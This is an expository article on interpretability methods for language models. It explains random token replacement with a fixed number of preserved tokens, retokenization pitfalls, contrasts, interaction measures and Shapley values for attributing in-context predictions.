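# Random replacement of prompt tokens with a fixed number preserved: finding what drives in-context predictions in language models

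## What editing a prompt can reveal about a prediction

Random token replacement is a method for finding which parts of a text a language model's prediction depends on. A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next piece, or token. The experimenter leaves a set number of the prompt's tokens unchanged, replaces the others with random ones, and measures how the probability of the continuation changes. The method is most useful on prompts with a lot of repetition, such as a question that follows several solved examples. Many features of such a prompt recur together, so people can't tell from reading it which ones the prediction depends on.

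### Tokens, probabilities and attention

Tokens are the entries in a model's fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Meta's first LLaMA models. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gives an example from LLaMA, in which "objective" is one token but "subjective" is split into "subject" and "ive".

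A language model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) write the probability that the next token is tᵢ, given all the tokens before it, as p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). Context can change these probabilities a lot. After the label "subjective" had appeared in a prompt, LLaMA gave "ive" an average probability of 0.9998 following "subject" over the next twelve occurrences. To generate text, software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

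The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so researchers usually work with natural logarithms, which add. The unit is the nat. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a gain of two nats multiplies it by about seven. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 and a rise from 0.1 to 1 are both tenfold, or about 2.3 nats, but the first is barely visible on a plot of raw probabilities.

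Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and revises these lists through a stack of layers. The prediction comes from the list at the last position, after the last layer. Attention is the step in which one position reads earlier ones. Each layer contains several attention heads, and for position i each head computes a weight α(i, j) for every position j up to and including i. The weights add up to one. The head then forms a weighted sum:

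output at i = sum over j ≤ i of α(i, j) × v(j)

Here v(j), the "value", is what the head takes from position j. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only way information passes between tokens in this design. So if changing a word twenty tokens back alters the prediction, the effect reached it through attention, possibly in several steps by way of the positions in between.

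### Tasks set by example

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task on the strength of examples in its prompt, with no change to the weights that training gave it. The examples are called demonstrations. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, print a prompt with two of them, from a collection of news articles that the model must sort by topic. An instruction at the top names the four topics: World, Sports, Business and Technology. The rest has this structure, with the articles cut short:

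| | Format tokens | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | "Article:" and "Answer:" | "Radio veteran Karmazin joins Sirius" | "Business" |
| Second demonstration | "Article:" and "Answer:" | "Numbers point to NY" | "Sports" |
| Question | "Article:" and "Answer:" | the article to sort | left for the model to predict |

Format tokens are the parts that recur in every demonstration, line breaks included. (Bai and colleagues call them template tokens.)

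Reading a prompt doesn't show whether the model gets the task from the pairing of content with label, such as one kind of article with "Business" and another with "Sports". Most people would guess that it does, but the evidence is mixed. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance only marginally. The range of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format mattered more. But in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) used invented labels, with "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and found that the pairing was decisive. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the demonstrations reversed the model's preference between the two, with a shift of 7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. The results plausibly differ because "Business" already has a meaning that the model can use, while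 "foo" has none.

### The repeated sentence

The same difficulty appears in a much simpler case. When a prompt to LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the first LLaMA models, repeats the sentence "Answer is A" many times, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" climbs from 0.03 to almost 1, a gain of about 3.5 nats in log-probability. This happens even though the text contains no question for A to answer.

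Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, had studied this effect in whole sentences. They were trying to solve a practical problem. A model that always outputs the most probable token tends to repeat itself, and one of theirs kept restating the location of a lunar crater. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence back to back; the rate is about 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The model's repetition is therefore unlikely to come simply from imitating its training text.

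To measure the effect of repetition, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 750 million parameters on that corpus. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one up to 100 times, and compared every token's probability with its probability in the first copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges", for instance, they would compare the second "oranges" with the first. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, with almost no dips, until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect. It also occurred in the random strings, so it does not require meaningful text, although the probabilities rose faster in ordinary sentences.

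Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) includes a check on one sentence, about a peaceful cemetery, and the probabilities saturate within a few copies. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) extends the idea to models that listen and talk at once. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple", the more often the two models they tested repeated it over the next twenty seconds.

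The rise depends on where the probability is measured. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated single nouns up to thirty times. Right after the block of copies, the noun's probability climbed and levelled off. After a fresh clause following the block, it rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B it went from 0.223 at three copies to 0.065 at thirty. The average curves turned down before thirty copies in 12 of the 13 models. These curves are better evidence than Wang's headline statistic, each word's drop from its own peak, because that drop cannot be negative. In "Answer is A" the prediction is made inside the repeated pattern, where repetition helps most.

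Repeating the sentence more times cannot show which tokens in the context cause the rise, because each new copy changes several things at once that could cause it. Each copy adds another "A", another "is" directly before an "A", another "Answer" two places before one, and another instance of the whole three-word sequence. It also makes the text longer and more regular.

Editing the repeated copies of "Answer is A" in a prompt can show which words the prediction depends on. Suppose the experimenter replaces "Answer" with a different random word each time, so the context reads "Window is A", "Seven is A", "Gently is A". If the probability of "A" after "is" climbs as before, the word "Answer" was not needed, but if the climb disappears, it was. The experimenter can also replace "is", or both words.

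### Intervening and observing

An edit of this kind is an intervention: the experimenter changes one thing on purpose, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. For a prompt x, an edited prompt x′ and a continuation y, the effect is

log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a set of tokens as influencing an output if removing the tokens would substantially affect it. A model computes its probabilities from the tokens by fixed arithmetic, and chance enters only afterwards, when software picks a token. So if two prompts differ in one token, that difference is the whole cause of any difference between the two probability distributions. How to describe the cause is still open to argument, because replacing a token adds a new one as well as removing the old one.

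Reading attention weights takes less computation than editing the prompt, because the model runs only once, but a large weight doesn't always mean that a token matters to the prediction. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the marker that opens every text, which carries no information about what the text contains. They also saw how this can happen in one head of another model, Gemma 7B. The head was in effect idle, because the value at the opening marker was so small that even a large weight on it added almost nothing to the head's output.

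Researchers had already debated this with older networks. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain predictions, because very different weights can often give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computed them and searched for alternatives separately for each example. They said the existence of such alternatives shows only that the weights are one explanation among several possible ones. They also found that some of the test tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, making all the weights equal lowered the accuracy score (F1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. Their reply is fair, but it leaves open whether a given weight in a given model indicates what would happen if the token were different.

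Experiments on transformers suggest that raw attention weights often reveal little about what drives a prediction. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, pushed attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation, and confirmed that these tokens received 16 to 24% more of it. Predictions in GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not improve, and a larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse. They confirmed the increase only at short range, but some of the null results concern tokens much further back, which weakens the test. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five messages inserted into a model's context. The scrambled message drew the most attention but had no effect on behaviour.

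Attention weights can still be useful, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed interventions to learn which heads were informative. They found that averaging the weights over all heads predicts the effect of removing tokens well in some models and badly in others. They then fitted a separate coefficient for each head to the measured effects of random removals, and the weighted combination did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text.

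### Which tokens, and by what process

Editing a prompt shows which tokens the model's output depends on. How the model computes its output from those tokens is a separate question, and answering one may not answer the other.

Gao and Gao's study addresses both what the output depends on and how the model produces it. They built pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one chosen span. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, moved the model 2.87 nats away from the right answer. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length moved it by 0.08 nats. So the output depends on the class of the sentence and hardly at all on its wording. Editing the text was enough to show this, but to learn about the process they had to copy internal values from one run into the other. Their account includes details that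 no prompt edit would have shown. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of the label after it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the question's class with these stored classes and copy out the matching labels.

A token can matter throughout training while its role reverses. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In a small model, Pythia 160M, they overwrote the internal state at the second "John" with random numbers. Early in training, this moved the balance between the names towards "Mary" by 0.92 nats, but at the end of training it moved the balance away from "Mary" by 4.13 nats. The statement that the prediction depends on what happens at the second "John" is true at both stages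 but leaves out this reversal.

In the repeated sentence, too, edits alone may not identify the mechanism behind the prediction. Suppose they show that the rise of "A" depends on the "is" before it. An induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of "is" and promotes whatever followed them, would produce that result. A process that favours any token frequent in the context might also produce it, if "is" signals that such a token should come next.

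### Three meanings of masking

Papers in this area use "masking" for three operations. In random replacement, it means changing the text by putting a random token in place of the original, so no position in the model receives the original. The mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which tokens are kept and which are replaced.

Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged but stops some positions from attending to others. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that sets the chosen attention weights to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add to one. How much this removes depends on which positions can still attend to the token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues block a token in every layer and head, which comes close to deleting it. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues blocked only attention from the final question. With a Llama 2 model,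 hiding the demonstrations' content words from the question lowered accuracy on the news task from 85.0% to 82.4%. The question could still get information about those words indirectly, because it could attend to the format tokens, which had attended to the content words. Bai and colleagues conclude that the content contributes through this route, so the small drop doesn't show that the content words barely matter. Replacing the words in the text would have blocked this route too.

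The third meaning comes from a different family of models, BERT and its successors. During their training, a reserved symbol, [MASK], replaces a token, and the model predicts the missing token from the text on both sides. Wang's study includes four such models. In them, the symbol marks where the experimenter wants a prediction, as the end of the text does in a model like LLaMA. LLaMA wasn't trained with this symbol, so typing [MASK] into its prompt would just add a few ordinary tokens, with their own effects.

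## How random replacement is carried out

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted the repeated-sentence experiment that Xu and colleagues had run a year earlier, replacing some of the tokens in every copy with random ones. They were testing how much of a sentence has to recur before its tokens become more probable.

The main experiments used 1,000 meaningless sentences, each with a randomly chosen length of 5 to 10 tokens and every token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. One begins "Green Ou incarcer hijab ura". Other tests used real sentences from Wikipedia and from books. Tokens combined at random have rarely appeared together in the training text, so if one makes another more probable, the model has almost certainly picked up the connection from the prompt.

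### The steps

The procedure for one sentence of L tokens, of which the experimenter wants to preserve k, goes as follows.

1. Tokenize the sentence, which gives the tokens w₁, …, w_L.
2. Draw a mask m₁, …, m_L with exactly k ones in random positions. The same mask applies to every copy of the sentence.
3. Make a copy. Keep each token marked 1, and put a random token in the place of each token marked 0. Every entry in the vocabulary is equally likely, except for special tokens such as the marker that opens a text, which are left out.
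4. Make further copies in the same way, with new random tokens each time. Yan and colleagues used 20 copies.
5. Join the copies end to end and put a prefix before the first one.
6. Run the model and record the probability of each preserved token in each copy.

Steps 2 and 3 rest on a replacement function and a constraint on the mask:

R(w, m) = w if m = 1, and r if m = 0

m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L = k

The random token r is different for each position and each copy of the prompt. Shuffling a list of k ones and L − k zeros gives a mask that preserves exactly k of the prompt's L tokens. Because k is fixed, any two masks being compared preserve the same number of tokens.

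With eight tokens and two preserved, there are 28 possible masks, and in seven of them the preserved tokens are adjacent. For a sentence of L tokens, the share of such masks is 2/L, which falls from 40% for five tokens to 20% for ten. An average over random masks therefore mixes close pairs with distant ones in proportions that depend on sentence length. Yan and colleagues set the distance themselves in a separate experiment. They also used masks with all the ones at the end, which preserve a closing phrase, such as "is red" in "Apple is red", "Orange is red", "Banana is red".

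### An example

The paper illustrates the scattered masks with the sentence "Apple there is red" and the mask (1, 0, 1, 1):

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 1 | Apple | there | is | red |
| Copy 2 | Apple | logo | is | red |
| Copy 3 | Apple | juice | is | red |

The three copies together form the prompt "Apple there is red Apple logo is red Apple juice is red". The experimenter then starts a fourth copy, again replacing the second token with a random one, say "window". After adding "Apple window is" to the prompt, the experimenter measures the model's probability of "red" as the next token.

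In the real prompts, uniform draws mostly produce word fragments and unrelated words, and rarely one that fits the sentence as well as "juice" does in the example. The example also keeps the original "there" in the first copy, whereas the paper's formula replaces the masked tokens in every copy. This makes no difference with random sentences, because the original token was itself a random draw.

This mask can't show whether "red" depends on "Apple" or on "is", since it preserves both. The experimenter could find out by comparing (1, 0, 0, 1) with (0, 0, 1, 1), which each preserve "red" and one other token.

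### The outcome

The measure is an average over the preserved tokens in the Nth copy:

TP(N) = (1/k) × sum over l of m_l × p(w_l | copies 1 to N − 1, and the first l − 1 tokens of copy N)

Xu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the sentence. Multiplying by m_l instead excludes the replaced positions, whose tokens are random and can't be predicted. On average, any model gives a token drawn uniformly from 32,000 a probability of one in 32,000. If two of eight tokens were preserved, including the replaced positions would limit the average to about 0.25, even if the model predicted both preserved tokens perfectly.

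One run of the model gives the whole curve from the first copy to the twentieth, because later copies don't affect probabilities measured in earlier ones.

The average hides differences between the preserved tokens. If two of them have an average probability of 0.3, it could be 0.3 for both, or 0.6 for the second and almost nothing for the first. Only the uneven split suggests that the first token triggers the second. The average also uses raw probabilities, in which gains at the low end barely show. It would be better to store the log-probability of each preserved token separately and average later. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) comes close to this by plotting the probability of the actual token at every position in the prompt.

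Xu and colleagues also counted how often the repeated token both gained probability and became the model's top prediction. This count is more useful for predicting what the model would write, because a token can gain a lot of probability without becoming the top prediction.

### What the choices prevent

Yan and colleagues tokenize the text before replacing anything so that the number of tokens stays the same. Replacing whole words would change that number whenever the new word split into more or fewer tokens than the old one. For example, replacing "objective" with "subjective" in a LLaMA prompt adds a token and moves every later token by one position. Any change in the prediction could then come from the new word or from the shift.

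Drawing a new random token for each copy matters even more. If the experimenter drew "logo" once and used it in every copy, the prompt would repeat "Apple logo is red" twenty times. All four tokens would still be preserved from copy to copy, so the mask would change the wording without removing any of the repetition.

Special tokens have specific functions. A marker that ends a document, for instance, could lead the model to treat everything before it as unrelated to what follows. Yan and colleagues excluded these tokens "to ensure that all random tokens are valid", but a vocabulary contains other unusual entries. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes tokens that no text ever produces, usually because of a mistake in setting up the tokenizer, and tokens that hold only part of a character. A uniform draw is as likely to pick any one of these as any common word. The experimenter can find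 tokens that no text produces by tokenizing each entry's own text and checking that the same single token comes back. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) extends this test to partial characters and notes that some tokenizers have a shortcut that makes every entry pass, so the shortcut must be switched off before testing.

The prefix probably keeps the first copy away from the start of the text, where the model has no context. It appears only once, so it adds no repetition. Yan and colleagues don't give its length in their appendix, but they followed the earlier experiment, and the command Xu, Liu and colleagues published for that experiment sets a prefix length of 50.

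A separator between copies would be more of a problem, because a line break after each copy recurs as regularly as any preserved token but isn't counted in the mask. The formula in the paper avoids this by joining the copies directly. Anyone who adds a separator should use the same one in every condition.

### Accidental matches

A random token can happen to be the same as a preserved one. With eight tokens, two of them preserved, and 20 copies, the experimenter makes 6 × 20 = 120 draws. Each has a one in 32,000 chance of matching a given preserved token, so the chance of at least one match in the prompt is

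1 − (1 − 1/32,000)^120 ≈ 0.0037

This happens in about 0.4% of prompts for one preserved token, and in about 0.75% for either of the two. Even when it does, the token appears 21 times instead of 20, which is very unlikely to change the result.

Random tokens match each other more often. The 120 draws form 7,140 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches is about 20%. But the chance that at least two copies have the same random token in the same position is only about 3.5%, and one such match among 20 copies would be far too little to form a pattern.

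These figures depend on the size of the pool. An experimenter who wants readable prompts might instead draw from a list of 500 familiar words. A preserved token on that list would reappear by chance in about 21% of prompts. The simplest solution is to remove the preserved tokens from the pool. *Beyond Semantics* does this in an experiment where random tokens separate the occurrences of one recurring token, and it also prevents any random token from appearing twice in the same gap. Both precautions are usually worth taking.

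### The exact period

Because replacement keeps the length constant, every copy of "Apple there is red" has four tokens, and "red" always comes exactly four positions after the previous "red". A model could therefore predict "red" by copying the token four positions earlier, without using "Apple" or "is". That rule would fail at the replaced position, but the outcome measure excludes replaced positions, so the failure wouldn't show up in the results. Yan and colleagues used sentences of different lengths, but the spacing within each prompt is always constant, so averaging over 1,000 sentences doesn't remove this shortcut.

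Some evidence suggests that language models can track a period. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on texts that switched between English and German on a schedule with a period of three or four. Even when the most recent language was the same, the probability of an English or a German continuation depended on the position in the schedule. The effect ranged from 1.78 to 4.14 in log odds and had the opposite sign in an untrained model. However, these periods are counted in sentences, and a change of language is much easier to notice than one token recurring among random ones. I would not assume the effect is as large in Yan and colleagues' prompts, but the basic procedure does not rule it out.

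The experimenter can break the period by adding between zero and four extra random tokens at the end of each copy, which varies the distance from one "red" to the next but keeps "is" directly before "red". A transformer can still find the pattern. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained very small models to find an earlier token at a randomised distance and produce the token that followed it, and their unmodified baseline reached 0.99 within 500 training steps.

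Another option is to keep the 20 regular copies but insert three random tokens before "is" in the last one. If the prediction depends on "is", "red" should still be probable right after it. If it depends on the repeat interval, the probability of "red" should peak four positions after the previous "red", wherever "is" appears.

### Prompts sent as text

The procedure assumes that the model receives the exact list of tokens the experimenter built. With an open model such as LLaMA, the experimenter can supply that list directly. Many hosted models accept only text, so the experimenter has to turn the tokens into a string, which the server may tokenize into a different list.

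*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives a small example with a vocabulary of five tokens: "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat". Its tokenizer splits the string "catt" into "cat" and "t". Suppose random replacement produces the sequence "c", "at", "t", in which "at" is a preserved token. These tokens also spell "catt", so the server turns the string into two tokens instead of three. The preserved token is lost, and every later token moves one position earlier.

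The shift alone can badly disrupt work that depends on exact positions. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a method for hiding a message in generated text, one bit per token. If tokenizing the text again adds or removes a single token, the message usually becomes unreadable.

Ordinary model output usually keeps the same tokens when it is decoded to text and tokenized again. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) sampled 2,048 answers to school mathematics problems from the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 4.1% of them came back with different tokens. Random sequences probably change much more often. A model learns from text that a tokenizer has split in the usual way, so it mostly produces tokens that follow the same splits, while uniform draws ignore how neighbouring tokens combine.

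In the chat system that *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) examines, the server rebuilds the whole conversation from structured fields at every turn and then tokenizes it again. An interface that takes and returns tokens would avoid this.

Where no such interface exists, the experimenter can at least test each prompt in advance with the model's own tokenizer, if the developer has published it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls the sequence that a tokenizer assigns to a string its canonical tokenization. A prompt x is safe to send as text if

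x = T(decode(x))

where decode turns tokens into a string and T gives the canonical tokenization. If the two sides differ, the experimenter draws new random tokens and tries again. *Look It Up* uses a similar loop while generating text, at a cost of about 0.7 milliseconds per token with Llama 2 7B. The test has to cover the whole prompt, because a token that is safe beside one neighbour may merge with another.

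The same test is useful for open models. A sequence such as "c", "at", "t" never occurs in normally tokenized text, and *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* proves that its true probability there is zero. Giving it directly to a model is therefore a stranger input than a string of unrelated words. Redrawing removes these sequences, but the draws are then no longer uniform, since tokens that merge easily with their neighbours are rejected more often. An experimenter who redraws should use the same rule for every mask, so that the replacement tokens come from the same kind of pool in each condition.

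## Why the number of preserved tokens is held fixed

Suppose each preserved token in an eight-token prompt raises the outcome by 0.1. A mask that preserves six tokens then gives an outcome 0.4 higher than a mask that preserves two. If the six are content words and the two are format tokens, the experimenter would probably conclude that content matters more, even though all eight tokens matter equally.

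This mistake is easy to make with real prompts because their parts differ greatly in length. A mathematics question might take up forty tokens and "Answer:" only two, so replacing the question removes twenty times as much of the original text. A fairer test would compare the loss of "Answer:" with the loss of two tokens elsewhere in the prompt.

Yan and colleagues used this kind of control when they trained small language models on partly masked text. For one model, they masked the tokens in each prompt that would appear again in the continuation, and for another they masked the same number of tokens at random. The first model had the larger prediction error, so losing the repeated tokens did more harm than losing as many random ones. Their experiment on solved mathematics problems has no such control. They masked parts of the demonstrations cumulatively, so each condition had less intact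 text than the one before.

### Measures that reward keeping more text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found the same confound in Soft-NC and Soft-NS, two published measures for grading attribution methods, which score the importance of each token in a prompt. Both measures treat a token's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability, blanks out the rest, and checks how close the model's output stays to the original. Soft-NC instead removes each token with that probability and gives a better grade for a larger change in the output.

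The expected number of tokens kept under Soft-NS is the sum of the scores. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text and tends to get a better grade. Huang and Chan measured this on film reviews with a Llama model:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
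| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores contain no information about the text, yet they beat every method except Grad-ELLM.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target share of tokens to keep. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 keep 2.4 of four tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which keep 1.64 tokens and leave the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeated this for every share from 5% to 95%, in steps of five points, and graded each method on the whole curve. With this correction, random scores came last on average for Soft-NS in both Llama and Mistral. For Soft-NC, they still beat at least two of the eight real methods in each model, so differences in the number of tokens kept were not the only problem with that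 measure.

The correction equalises the expected share, but the actual number of preserved tokens still varies from one draw to the next. This variation hardly matters in a long review. In a sentence of eight tokens, each kept with probability 1/4, exactly two tokens are kept in only 31% of draws, and none are kept in 10%. Fixing the number of preserved tokens avoids this variation.

### What one count can measure

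A fixed count has a cost, which is easiest to see when the effects of the tokens simply add up. Let

outcome = a + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b_L m_L

where a is the outcome with every token replaced and b_i is the effect of preserving token i. The experimenter runs all the masks that preserve exactly k of the L tokens. The natural estimate for token i is a contrast, D_i: the mean outcome of the masks that preserve it, minus the mean outcome of the masks that replace it.

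The other tokens don't cancel out of this contrast. When a mask preserves token i, it has k − 1 places left for the other L − 1 tokens, so each of them appears in a fraction (k − 1)/(L − 1) of such masks. When a mask replaces token i, all k places go to the others, and the fraction is k/(L − 1). Each of the other tokens is therefore slightly rarer in the first group, by 1/(L − 1), and

D_i = b_i − (sum of b_j over all j ≠ i)/(L − 1)

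The contrast equals the token's own effect minus the average effect of the others. The count k has dropped out.

Four tokens with effects of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 can serve as a check. With a = 0 and two tokens preserved, there are six masks:

| Preserved | A and B | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three masks that preserve A average 0.467, and the three that replace it average 0.133. The difference is 0.333, which matches 0.4 − 0.2/3.

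For B, the same calculation gives −0.067, even though preserving B raises the outcome. D has no effect, and its contrast is −0.2. A negative contrast means only that a token's effect is smaller than the average effect of the others, so it isn't evidence that the token lowers the probability.

More masks with the same number of preserved tokens would not determine the individual effects. If all four effects were 0.1 larger and a were 0.2 lower, the six outcomes would be the same. With one count, the experimenter can therefore find how much more A contributes than B, but needs a second count to find how much either contributes. The mean outcome is 0.30 with two tokens preserved and 0.45 with three, so the average effect is 0.15. Adding (L − 1)/L times A's contrast gives 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.333 = 0.4 for A, and the same calculation gives the correct values for the other three effects.

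Using a second count brings back some of the original problem. Suppose the outcome also depends on the amount of intact text, perhaps because a prompt full of random tokens disrupts the model. Whatever its form, this contribution cancels at a single count because it is the same for every mask, but it does not cancel between two counts, so the 0.15 would include it. I don't think statistics alone can solve this problem. Anyone who reports absolute effects has to decide whether to include the general benefit of one more intact token.

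The same extra term appears in research on training data. *TRAK* (2023), which traces a model's predictions to its training examples, equates a contrast over random subsets of fixed size with the average effect of adding one example. This assumes that one extra example leaves the mean outcome unchanged, which is reasonable for a large training set. But in the four-token sentence, the term this assumption drops accounts for all of D's contrast.

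### Tokens that can replace each other and tokens that need each other

If the effects don't add up, the choice of count decides what the experiment can detect. Take four tokens again and let the outcome be either 1 or 0. In one case A or B alone is enough to produce a 1. In the other case both are needed. C and D do nothing. These are the results for A:

| | One preserved | Two preserved | Three preserved | Leave-one-out |
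|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with the prompt that lacks only A. If B is enough by itself, removing A changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant. When exactly one token is preserved, preserving A always gives 1. The three masks that replace A preserve B, C or D, and only the one that preserves B gives 1, so their average is 1/3. The difference between preserving and replacing A is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

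The pattern reverses when the prediction requires both tokens. Preserving only one token never keeps the pair, so every outcome is 0 and A again looks irrelevant. Leave-one-out breaks the pair whenever it removes A, so A's estimated effect is 1. An experimenter who used only one of these designs would miss one kind of dependence.

When two tokens are preserved, A's contrast is 1/3 in both cases, so it shows that A matters but not which case holds. The overall mean distinguishes them, because five of the six masks give a 1 if either token is enough, but only one does if both are needed.

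Real inputs contain both pairs that overlap and pairs that work together. *ModelLens* (2026), a system for choosing the best AI model for a task, uses each candidate's name and description. The name and the description each helped a lot alone, but using both helped much less than the sum of their separate gains, because they largely identify the same model. Leave-one-out tests did not reveal this overlap. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of words that work together in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a sentiment classifier's output from positive to negative. Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which misses that the praise comes from their combination.

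### Interactions

An interaction is a change in one token's effect that depends on whether another token is present. Write v(S) for the outcome when the mask preserves the tokens in the set S and replaces the rest. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, define the interaction between i and j, given S, as

Δ(i, j, S) = [v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)]

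The first bracket is the effect of i when j is present, and the second is its effect when j is absent. If the effects are additive, the interaction is zero. With S empty, A and B have an interaction of (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1 if either is enough, and (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1 if both are needed. So the interaction distinguishes the two cases that looked identical at a count of two.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that a score for a single feature mixes its own contribution with its interactions with other features. They trained small networks to recognise artificial languages and used them to test methods for separating the two. In one language, a string was valid only if its first two symbols were identical, so neither symbol was informative without the other. The methods varied widely in how well they recovered such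 rules, and success on these languages did not reliably predict success on a large language model.

The definition of interaction does not hold the number of preserved tokens fixed. If S contains s tokens, the four outcomes come from masks that preserve s, s + 1 and s + 2 tokens. Suppose each additional intact token helps less than the last, so that preserving one token beyond S has a benefit of 0.3 and preserving two has a benefit of 0.4, whichever tokens they are. Every pair then has an interaction of 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2, as if any two tokens could partly replace each other.

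A comparison of four masks at the same count avoids this:

v(A and B) + v(C and D) − v(A and C) − v(B and D)

Each token appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so additive effects cancel, as does any effect of the number of tokens preserved. The result is −1 if either A or B alone is enough and 1 if both are needed. However, an interaction between C and D, A and C, or B and D would also change the result. The comparison works best when the experimenter already knows that C and D are inert, or when the result is averaged over many choices of C and D.

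Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Suppose each of two tokens multiplies a probability by ten, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 with either one and to 0.1 with both. The tokens don't interact in log-probabilities, but in raw probabilities their interaction is 0.09 − 0.009 = 0.081. A reported interaction therefore means little unless the researcher states the scale.

Deng and colleagues measured how strongly image, point-cloud and language networks use interactions between pairs of inputs at each size of S, the set of other inputs present. Interactions were strong when S contained few or nearly all of the other inputs, and weak in between. The researchers attribute this to training, where the many different contexts of intermediate size make the training signal unstable. With ten inputs, a pair has one context of size zero but 70 of size four. Preserving half the tokens may therefore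 be a poor way to look for interactions. However, their networks received baseline values in place of the missing inputs, and random tokens might give a different pattern.

### Averaging over every count

If each count shows something different, one option is to average over all of them. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this. *Compositional RL* (2026) uses it to divide credit among language models that solve problems together. The calculation assembles the team one member at a time, in every possible order, and averages what a given member adds on joining. For tokens, the formula is

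φ_i = sum over S of [|S|! (L − |S| − 1)!/L!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other tokens and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. There are (L − 1)!/(|S|! (L − |S| − 1)!) sets of each size, and multiplying this number by the weight gives 1/L. Every size from 0 to L − 1 therefore has the same total influence on the result.

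*Compositional RL* lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets: the values sum to the total outcome being explained, interchangeable tokens get equal values, a token that never changes anything gets zero, and when outcomes are added together, their values add too. With the effects 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the Shapley values are the same four numbers, without the correction that a fixed count needs.

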